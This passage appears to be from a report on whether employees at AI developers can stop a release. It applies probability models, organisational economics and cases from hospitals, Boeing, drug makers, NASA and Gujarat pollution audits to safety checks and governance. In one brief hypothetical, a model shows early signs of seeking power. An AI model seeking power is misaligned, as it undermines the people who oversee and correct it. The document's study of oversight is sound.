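| General list or warning about bias | Little or no effect | No direct test | No good evidence of an effect |
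| Second nurse for medicines | Mixed results | Nurses often cut corners on the check itself | No direct test |
| Nurse with stop authority | Corrects lapses at the bedside | Probably corrects these too, but the forms do not give the doctor's reason | No direct test |
| Independent review of a big decision | Correlation only | No direct test | Correlation only |
| Having to justify a decision | More careful thinking under narrow conditions | No direct test | Can reduce or worsen it, depending on the audience and timing |

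The evidence that a checker helps is therefore stronger for missed steps than for wishful judgement. One way to make a judgement easier to check is to turn it into an observable criterion before anybody knows the result. McKinsey Quarterly recommends that strategists fix their decision criteria in advance, so that managers can't easily change them later to favour the option they prefer. An AI developer could write down which test score would block a release before running the test. The checker would then only have to compare two numbers, but someone would still have to choose the right test and score.

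## Theory of when an employee will stop an employer

A checker who sees that a test score is over the limit still has to object, and somebody then has to act on the objection. A simple probability model separates these steps and helps show where a check on an AI release is likely to fail.

### How often a skipped step gets through

Suppose that people skip a required step with probability p. The checker notices the skip with probability d, challenges a skip they have noticed with probability s, and wins the challenge with probability u. A skip is put right only if all three things happen, so the share of procedures or releases that go ahead with an uncorrected skip is

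p(1 − dsu)

The three probabilities multiply, so a small weakness in each makes a larger one in the whole check. If d, s and u are each 0.9, their product is 0.73 and the check misses more than a quarter of the skips.

Before nurses at Johns Hopkins had the authority to stop a procedure, doctors missed a step in 10 of 26 procedures (0.385). In the first month after nurses were given that authority, they intervened in 12 of 38 (0.316). If doctors were still skipping steps at the earlier rate, d × s was 0.316 ÷ 0.385, or about 0.82. Pronovost said the rule never led to a controversy, so u was probably close to 1. Under those assumptions, about 7% of procedures went ahead with a missed step uncorrected, compared with 38% before.

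This estimate is weak. By the second period the doctors knew that nurses were watching, and they may have become more careful. If they missed a step in only 32% of procedures, the nurses caught every lapse. The samples are small. With 13 lapses in the first 26 procedures instead of 10, the estimate would be 0.63, and with seven it would be 1.17, which is impossible for a probability. Berenholtz and colleagues also report that three of the 38 later procedures were emergencies, in which nurses could not stop the doctor, while none of the first 26 were.

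Another problem with d is that both figures come from forms that nurses filled in, which omit any lapse that no nurse noticed. The 0.82 may therefore be closer to s alone, the share of noticed lapses that nurses challenged.

A hypothetical AI developer skips a required safety step in 40 of every 100 releases, and its checkers notice 90% of the skips. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Hypothetical developer | s | u | Releases with an uncorrected skip, out of 100 |
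|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers rarely object and rarely win | 0.2 | 0.3 | 38 |
| Checkers rarely object but usually win | 0.2 | 0.9 | 34 |
| Checkers usually object but rarely win | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Checkers usually object and usually win | 0.9 | 0.9 | 11 |

In the first row, the developer has observant checkers but gets almost no benefit from them. Training them to speak up or promising to back them helps only modestly unless the developer does both.

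A single value of u can also mislead. A company could have a high average because it upheld nine stops out of ten, even if those nine caused little disruption and the one it rejected was very disruptive and mattered most.

### When a checker will object

In practice s depends on u, because people are more willing to object when they expect to win. A checker has reason to challenge a skipped step when

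u × V > c

V is the value the checker places on preventing the harm, allowing for the chance that skipping the step would have done no harm. c is how bad the consequences of objecting would be for the checker, who might face an awkward conversation or lose a promotion or a job. The checker's decision depends on their own estimate of u, which may be wrong.

Suppose a nurse has u = 0.95, V = 10 and c = 1, in arbitrary units. Then uV is 9.5, which is greater than c, so she objects. A safety employee at an AI developer may care five times as much about the harm (V = 50), but if u is 0.1 and c is 20, uV is only 5 and the employee stays silent. The employee would need a 40% chance of winning for an objection to be worthwhile.

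A checklist can lower c. The nurses at Johns Hopkins told Berenholtz and colleagues that they felt more comfortable intervening because the form had set an expectation, which made an unpleasant encounter with the doctor less likely.

A checker has much more to lose by objecting if the person being checked controls the checker's job. A resident at Johns Hopkins could be rude to a nurse but could not dismiss her, and a different doctor settled any dispute. If a safety employee objects to the chief executive's launch, the chief executive may decide both the objection and the employee's next promotion. That lowers u and raises c. It may also lower d, since an employee can avoid having to choose between the job and an objection by not looking closely at the results.

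Expensive delays mainly affect u. Suppose that stopping a central-line insertion wastes $50 of staff time. Berenholtz and colleagues put the extra cost of an infection at $45,254, so the stop pays for itself if about one in 900 such stops prevents an infection. If a month's delay costs an AI developer $50 million and a harmful release would cost it $1 billion, one stop in 20 has to prevent such a release, which is much harder to argue for on ambiguous evidence. The developer may also ignore harm to outsiders that it will never have to pay for, and so reject stops that would benefit the public.

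How often stops happen also matters, because checkers learn from earlier disputes. A checker who starts with no idea of the odds and sees k out of n challenges succeed can estimate the next one's chance of success as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If all 12 interventions in the first month at Johns Hopkins succeeded, a nurse who knew about them would put u at 13/14, or 93%. An AI developer makes far fewer major releases than a hospital unit makes insertions, so its checkers may have no precedents. Their estimate would then be 50%, and a single rejected stop would cut it to 33%. A rare stop also attracts more attention than a nurse's reminder, which is forgotten by the next shift, and the whole company may know who delayed the launch.

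### A right that a superior can take back

Developers could give a checker authority on paper to stop a release, but keep the power to overrule every stop. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who can always overrule a subordinate often won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

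In their model, a subordinate works to find a good project and recommends it, while the superior investigates separately. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, for fear of choosing something worse. If she becomes fully informed 60% of the time, the subordinate's work can determine the choice at most 40% of the time, so the subordinate has less reason to do it well. Giving the subordinate a decision right that the superior cannot revoke encourages more effort but reduces the superior's control.

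The model is about proposing projects, but it should largely apply to stopping them too. A checker whose findings the chief executive can always set aside has less reason to spend weeks looking for a flaw, which lowers d as well as u. A firm right to stop a release would give the checker more reason to search.

Aghion and Tirole also find that urgency and overload shift real authority to subordinates, because a busy superior cannot investigate. This could help a safety expert whose advice the chief executive has no time to question. But a hurried executive may approve the product team's recommendation instead.

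### When the checker and the person checked cooperate

The discussion so far has assumed that the checker wants to prevent the harm. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole examines what happens when a supervisor and the person supervised can gain by hiding the truth together.

The analysis has three parties: a principal who owns the work, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one example, a factory worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer tests a sample. The owner sees only that the pieces arrive, so she relies on the engineer's report.

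If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports many faults. If they can make side deals, this arrangement gives the worker a reason to bribe the engineer. When a bad report would cost the worker $100, he can offer the engineer $30 to leave out the faults, and both are better off. In this extreme case the engineer's reports are worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire him.

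Tirole expects most of these hidden payments to take forms other than money. As evidence that such coalitions exist, the working paper cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations. Foremen there usually sided with their workers, and managers found it very hard to learn from them what was going on.

The analysis implies several remedies, although each has a cost:

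- **Short relationships.** Long acquaintance makes it easier to trade favours, which Tirole suggests is one reason for consulting firms and for civil servants who move between posts. An AI developer could rotate its checkers, but would lose some of their knowledge of its models.
- **Fixed rules.** Impersonal rules leave the supervisor less discretion to sell. They suit observable items better than judgement items.
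- **Pay linked to what happens later.** If the owner eventually learns something about the quality of the pieces, she can make the engineer's pay depend on it. This is difficult when the harm from an AI model may be rare, delayed or hard to trace.
- **Outbidding the agent.** The owner can reward the engineer for reporting faults by more than the worker would pay to hide them. A checker with such a bonus may start to report faults that do not exist.

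The form of the evidence also matters. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) studies a similar arrangement in which collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, which others can verify. A checker has less opportunity to sell a false report about an observable item than a false opinion about whether the safeguards are good enough.

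Verifiable evidence is less useful if nobody collects it. In Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, the agent can reward the supervisor in advance for not monitoring at all. This reduces d in the probability model, whereas ordinary collusion reduces s.

All these remedies assume that the principal wants to know the truth, as the managers of the surgical unit at Johns Hopkins did. At an AI developer, a board of directors might want to know it too, but the person being checked is then the chief executive, who usually controls the checker's pay. Ordinary promotions and company shares can have the same effect as a bribe.

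### Internal audit

Having the checker report to the board is one way to reduce the chief executive's influence. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that companies building the most advanced models set up a team to judge whether their risk management works. The team would be organisationally independent of senior management and report to the board, typically to its audit committee.

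The proposal fits a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, which Schuett (2022) describes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The first line is the research and product teams, who manage the risks of their own work. The second line gives them expert help and challenges their decisions, but is still part of management. The third line is internal audit.

Schuett argues that the people who test a model often built it and want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Auditors could examine how the developer chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the developer was really following its safety framework or complying only superficially.

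An auditor could tell the board how far to trust the executives' reports on risk. Schuett also suggests that auditors act as a contact for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might believe that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead threatens to dismiss anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the auditors, who would report the concern to the board without making sensitive information public.

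In the model, this mostly raises u and lowers c, but it gives nobody the authority to stop a release. The auditor can only escalate, and the release goes ahead unless the board acts in time.

Schuett concedes that staff may find auditors annoying, or oppose them for fear of what the auditors will find. Audits can also delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months. Schuett argues that the delay could still be in a developer's interest, pointing out that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That loss shows that rushing can be expensive, although the mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous.

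Capture is a more serious limit. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so Schuett recommends outside auditors as well. The results also depend on who does the auditing, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

The evidence that the three lines work is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations used the arrangement, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though their perceptions may not match the real risk. Critics warn that extra layers create a false sense of security, because each group can assume that another is in charge.

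Schuett does not expect companies to solve the problem voluntarily, and concludes that regulation will eventually be necessary.

### Whether AI companies are organised to stop

A board can order a halt that the company is badly prepared to carry out. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Raymond Arnold (2023), who works on the online forum LessWrong, considers companies that plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Arnold argues that good technical methods are not enough for this plan. An indefinite pause must be a real possibility before each step, and everyone with power in the company must see being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

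Arnold gives several reasons to doubt that companies are ready. Careful work is slow and irritating, and staff who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. The signs that it is time to pause may be subtle and are easy to miss when noticing them would mean giving up a major plan.

During a pause, managers also have to find something for hundreds of people to do, and those people may fear for their jobs and press for work to resume. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work elsewhere. The probability model leaves out these problems because it assumes that an upheld challenge solves the problem. That is nearly true at a hospital, where a doctor who puts on a gown when challenged will usually keep it on.

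Arnold thinks that readiness to stop must be among a company's top three priorities, and that the leaders of AI companies seem to treat it as roughly their seventh. The ranking is a judgement based on experience of trying to change organisations and on conversations with people at AI companies. Arnold uses a group of five American hospitals to illustrate how long changing priorities could take. The group reported a steep fall in serious safety events over about eight years, though Arnold doubts its figures.

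The comparison with hospitals may be too favorable to AI companies. In an earlier post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), Arnold observes that hospitals, nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers repeat similar tasks and usually find out quickly when something goes wrong. Feedback in AI research is much slower and less certain.

Readers who commented on the 2023 post disagreed about the remedy. One argued that only outside regulation makes companies develop strong internal checks, and predicted that almost any company with good risk management would turn out to be regulated. This fits the theory, because a fine or a legal ban makes rejecting a stop worse for the employer than upholding it.

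Another reader thought companies designing computer chips or self-driving cars were a better comparison than hospitals. These companies often have large teams whose job is to find faults before launch, and senior executives review the evidence. But a faulty chip can ruin the company that made it, so its executives want to hear about the fault. Executives have less reason to want bad news if most of the harm would fall on other people.

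A third reply was that cultural change is too slow, and that an AI system should assess each new training job and reject dangerous ones. Such a system would have no career to protect. But the company would still choose it, set its instructions and decide whether to switch it off, so the company could capture an automatic checker too.

Arnold's demand that everyone be ready to stop might work better if each release had one named checker, like the safety lead in the experiment with AI agents. Arnold later wrote that a policy from the AI developer Anthropic was plausibly a step in the right direction, but was undecided about whether it could be enforced effectively.

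### The cost of wrongful stops

Making it easier to stop a release also makes it easier to stop one that has nothing wrong with it. At an AI developer, a mistaken stop could cost millions, keep a useful product from customers, and make management less willing to listen the next time.

The number of wrongful stops depends partly on how common real problems are. For the earlier hypothetical developer with the strong check, d, s and u are all 0.9. Suppose the checker also wrongly challenges 10% of the releases that have no skipped step, and management upholds 90% of those challenges. If 40 in 100 releases have a skipped step, there are about 29 correct stops and five wrongful ones. If the developer improves and skips a step in only five in 100 releases, there are about four correct stops and nine wrongful ones.

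So roughly 70% of the stops would now be mistakes, even though the checker is no worse than before. The check could still be worthwhile if each correct stop prevented enough harm, but managers who looked only at how often its stops were mistaken would be tempted to abolish it.

Rules that staff regard as excessive cause a similar problem. Arnold warns that people in biology laboratories come to see some precautions as a way for the institution to protect itself, and stop taking them seriously. A developer can reduce wrongful stops by limiting stop authority to observable items and sending disputed judgements to the board. It can also limit a stop to a few days unless someone senior extends it. A short stop is easier for management to uphold, but it may not leave enough time to repeat a test.

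## Employed checkers in aircraft, medicines, spaceflight and auditing

Aircraft makers and drug companies employ people whose job includes refusing to approve the company's own products. These checkers get their authority from a regulator or a statute, so the company cannot simply withdraw it, but the company still pays them. NASA has tried to protect the engineers who do this work by keeping their budgets out of the control of the managers they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who paid outside auditors and measured the effect.

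### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA has too few staff to do all this itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who know the product better than an outsider would. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

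*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this arrangement changed in 2009. Before then, the FAA appointed individual engineers, each of whom dealt with a contact at the agency. Since then, Boeing has appointed and managed its own "authorized representatives", of whom there were about 1,500 when the 737 MAX was under review. The FAA office overseeing them had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, or one engineer for about every 60 representatives.

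The FAA wanted fewer inquiries from individual engineers, so Boeing managers became intermediaries between the representatives and the agency's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would make.

Delegation was meant for routine, low-risk work, but it grew during the 737 MAX project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the design, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

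That same month, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. More than 520 took part, and 39% of those who responded said they had felt such pressure, most of them more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their double role as company experts and the FAA's representatives. Members of Congress later asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39%, and he replied that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but people can understand the process and still not feel safe using it.

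About a third of the representatives took part, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The published results do not show whether pressure led anyone to approve something they would otherwise have refused. The survey is good evidence that many checkers thought objecting could harm them, but weak evidence of how often this changed their decisions.

### What the checkers knew about the 737 MAX

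Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found four occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important that they did not pass on to the FAA:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
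- In 2016 a representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly and whether pilots could counteract it. Colleagues decided that it violated no real requirement, and Boeing made only minor adjustments.
- Between 2015 and 2018 several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.
- In 2017 a representative knew that a warning about disagreement between sensors did not work on most of the fleet.

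Boeing disputes the committee's reading of the first case. Its lawyer pointed out that the 2013 team agreed to keep the name MCAS, although the same record shows they meant to use it only inside the company.

These checkers noticed the problems, so better observation would not have helped. In the 2016 case the representative also raised the concern with colleagues but lost the argument, and nobody reported it to the FAA. The representatives had no specific duty to report such concerns. Boeing managers controlled the usual reporting channel, and the committee thinks a direct way to report to the FAA might have changed the outcome.

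A stricter check against the existing rules might not have stopped MCAS, though. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found that Boeing's actions on MCAS had complied with the regulations. A checker who may refuse approval only when a product breaks a listed requirement can do little about a danger the list leaves out.

Moving the checkers onto the government's payroll would not have been enough either. Some FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016, but they did not tell other FAA offices. The committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff answered, so the true share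 could be quite different.

### Boeing's checkers after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at a large-aircraft manufacturer to interfere with these checkers. Under the US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a supervisor who does so faces a personal civil penalty. Interference includes harassment, threats, other blatant attempts at influence, and giving checkers duties that conflict with their role. Quietly giving a checker a poor pay rating might not count as interference. A checker must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA.

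In an FAA survey from May to July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed still raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). The question was different from the one in 2016, so the two percentages do not show a trend.

Congress also ordered an expert review, which produced the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* in 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by reorganising its checkers, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that determined who was furloughed first. Some checkers said their assignments were changed, without their asking, after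 they raised concerns.

The panel found several gaps between the new structure and daily work. Some checkers had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The company supervisor who decided a checker's pay also took part in the annual audit of that checker's work. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms worked, Boeing supplied none. FAA staff also described cases where Boeing and FAA managers agreed to overrule the checkers and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them.

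The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A month later, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) that the FAA had not made Boeing give enough detail about allegations of undue pressure, and had no criteria for returning powers it had taken away from Boeing.

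A Boeing employee later applied the kind of pressure the law was meant to stop. A checker at the company had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and the employee pressed the checker to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. This was the legal maximum, but far less than the price of one aircraft. The agency's announcement does not mention whether the checker signed.

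The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality findings in its own weeks and Boeing's, and it returned the work on both models to Boeing from July 20, 2026.

Alternating weeks make a better test than a before-and-after comparison, because both checkers saw aircraft from the same factories in the same months. But the FAA's announcement gives no counts, and Boeing knew that the agency was comparing results, so employees might behave differently once the comparison ends. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters that the aim had been to be "more collaborative" without softening the requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

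The result also applies only to certificates for individual aircraft, where the checker compares a finished product with an approved design. Approving a new design requires more judgement, and the FAA has kept more of that work for itself. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

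### Drug makers that need a signature for every batch

Section 211.22 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit must review a batch's production records before the company releases the batch. The rule gives the authority to the unit, not to a named person.

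The quality control unit's authority is stronger in one way than that of the nurses at Johns Hopkins, because a batch stays in the warehouse until the unit approves it, whereas a doctor carries on unless a nurse objects. A timid checker can therefore delay a batch without confronting anybody, and a manager who wants it released has to get a signature that will later be evidence.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the unit to be independent of manufacturing, as its guidance *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) explains. But the company hires and pays the unit's staff, and the regulations give them no outside appeal if senior managers press them to approve.

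European law assigns this duty to individuals. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, normally someone with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject and two years' practical experience. The Qualified Person must ensure that each batch complies with the law and the product's authorisation, and certify this in a register. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. A national regulator can suspend a Qualified Person facing proceedings for failing in these duties.

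A Qualified Person may lose a promotion by refusing to sign a certificate, but wrongly signing one could end their career across the industry. That risk offers only partial protection, because the manufacturer chooses the Qualified Person and can look for a more agreeable one. An owner with the right qualifications may even fill the role, and then nobody independent checks the decision.

Qualified Persons also cannot inspect everything themselves. Annex 16 of the European manufacturing rules allows them to rely on other people's work for most of the checks, provided they have good reason to trust it. It also lets them certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the product still meets its specifications and the likely effect on quality is negligible. Deciding whether the effect is negligible requires judgement, and a delayed shipment gives the company a reason to want the Qualified Person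 to decide that it is.

Neither set of rules requires companies to publish how often these checkers refuse. In its 2016 draft guidance on quality metrics, the FDA proposed collecting the share of batches that each manufacturer accepted, but it never made reporting compulsory. That figure would have been ambiguous, because a company that accepts 99.9% of its batches may have either an excellent factory or a quality unit that approves too readily.

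Court cases give some idea of the pressure, although they cover only companies that got caught. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal judge restricted the practice of retesting a failed batch until it passed. If a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing any one test, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>) of passing at least one of four. Even if the company reports each result honestly, it can get the answer it wants by choosing when to stop testing. An AI developer that repeats a safety test after a failure should therefore report every run.

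Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at GlaxoSmithKline, went to the company's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, in 2002 to help fix problems that the FDA had found. By her account, she recommended that the company stop shipping products from the factory, but it did not, and it made her redundant in 2003. She sued on the government's behalf. In 2010, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $750 million and that a subsidiary would plead guilty to releasing adulterated drugs. Eckard received about $96 million. Under Tirole's theory, an award should outweigh what an employer offers for silence. One this large can, but Eckard's came seven years after she lost her job.

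Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled its entire product line in 2005 after the FDA found that laboratory staff, whose job was to check the drugs, had altered test results. The company's former head of quality control was among the employees who later pleaded guilty.

### Challenger and the engineers' objection

Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each rocket's sections. On January 27, 1986, the evening before the planned launch of Challenger, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature at the coldest previous launch. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing that night.

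According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), NASA officials strongly challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but said they would not launch against it, which gave Thiokol something close to the authority to stop the launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, during which one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including the head of engineering, then approved the launch without the support of the engineers who had objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

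The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". The engineers depended on Thiokol for their jobs, and Thiokol depended on NASA for its contract. A company checking its customer's work can be as compromised as an employee checking their employer's.

The engineers' objection also failed to reach the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval. Those officials did not know that a formal restriction on launches, imposed because of earlier O-ring damage, was in force, or that a NASA manager had waived it for six flights in a row. One manager could therefore override the restriction repeatedly without anyone more senior hearing of it.

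The engineers' evidence was less persuasive than it could have been. Their charts concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, where the link with temperature looked weak. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300. (The real odds are less extreme, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.)

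In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that NASA's culture gave little weight to concerns not backed by numbers. She disputes the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her account fits the repeated waivers and suggests that braver engineers would not have been enough. But the engineers did recommend a delay, and the managers changed their minds while the customer was waiting.

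### NASA's independent technical authority

Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted images of the wing to look for damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had been required to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal in 1986.

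The board recommended an independent authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up and revised it in 2006. Engineering, safety and health specialists now have their own chains of command, separate from those of the project managers, and a dispute can rise through both chains to the agency's administrator.

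Unlike a nurse with stop authority, a NASA specialist cannot always halt work during a dispute. NASA's project rules require the specialists' formal agreement before a project accepts remaining safety risks. In other disputes, a project manager may go ahead "at risk" while senior officials consider the matter, but must inform the next level up.

NASA tested the new arrangement almost immediately. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overrode them. The two officers did not contest the decision, partly because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely. Unlike in 1986, the person who approved the launch had heard the objection and publicly took responsibility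 for overriding it. Checkers at an AI developer might achieve at least this much even if the chief executive can overrule them.

### Why accident histories cannot settle the question

Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. If the risk of losing the shuttle was one in 50, it would have returned safely 98% of the time even if the decision to launch was reckless. The Challenger engineers' warnings also do not prove that managers should always accept such warnings.

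After a disaster, investigators can usually find someone who objected beforehand. But if someone objected before nine launches in ten, nine accidents in ten would follow an objection even if the objections were no better than guesses. Judging the checkers would require counting the objections made before safe flights and the stops that delayed a launch needlessly, which hardly anyone records.

The same problem affects the evidence on Boeing and the drug companies. Documents and testimony show who knew what and who overruled whom, which helps explain how a check can fail, but they don't show how often checks fail or whether a different employer would have prevented a particular accident. Reforms after an accident also arrive together, as the hospital measures did, and the accident itself may frighten people into being more careful.

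### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to an auditing system instead of reconstructing its failures. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have their pollution audited each year. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors, who send the results to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors are outside firms that cannot close a plant and depend on the plants for future work.

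The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the experiment made several changes over two years:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
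4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the group with the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Much of this reporting looks invented, whereas the auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's laboratory study were only biased towards their clients.

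Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so differences in honesty between firms cannot explain the result. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the reductions. Presumably these plants expected the regulator to act on a very bad reading once it was likely to receive one.

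This is the best evidence available that the same checkers behave differently when someone else chooses and pays them. The random assignment, the higher fee and the re-checks all started together, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also easy to re-measure, whereas re-checks of a judgement, such as whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate, would be less conclusive. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors, and advanced AI lacks the supply that Gujarat had.

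### The arrangements compared

| Checker | Who pays? | Who can dismiss the checker? | Who hears the appeal? | Legal duty | Who sees the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's representative | Boeing | Boeing; the FAA can also end the person's authority, but rarely does | Boeing's managers, then the FAA | To apply the FAA's standards on its behalf | Boeing, and the FAA when it reviews the work |
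| US drug quality control unit | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Senior managers | The company must give the unit authority to reject | Manufacturer and FDA inspectors |
| European Qualified Person | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; the regulator can suspend | No set route in the directive | Personal duty to certify each batch | Manufacturer and inspectors |
| NASA technical authority | NASA, outside the project's budget | NASA's senior managers, outside the project | Higher officials, up to the administrator | Agency policy | NASA's project and technical managers |
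| Gujarat auditor, usual system | The plant | The plant, by hiring another auditor | No internal appeal; the report goes to the regulator | To report pollution under the state's audit scheme | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, experiment | Central fund | Not the plant | As above | As above | As above, with re-checks of a sample |

None of the employed checkers is independent of the employer. The Qualified Person has the strongest personal reason to refuse to certify a batch. The Gujarat auditors in the experiment had the least reason to please the plant, and theirs is the only arrangement supported by experimental evidence.

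An AI developer could copy some of these features without a new law. It could require a named checker's signature for each release, pay that person from a budget the product team does not control, and keep a record of refusals and overrides for the board. But it could not give the checker a regulator to appeal to, or bar a checker who wrongly signs off a release from working elsewhere in the industry.

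## Who can block a release under AI developers' rules and the law

Several AI developers already have people who review a model before its release. Some can only advise, and the decision-maker can reject their recommendation. Others can delay a release until someone fixes a problem or a more senior person rules on it, much as the nurses at Johns Hopkins could delay an insertion. A few can refuse, and the release cannot go ahead without their agreement. A European Qualified Person has this power over a batch of medicine.

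### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, employees test new models during development and before release for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees from different parts of the company. If a model has reached a "High" level of ability, they also report on its safeguards. The group assesses the reports and recommends what to do.

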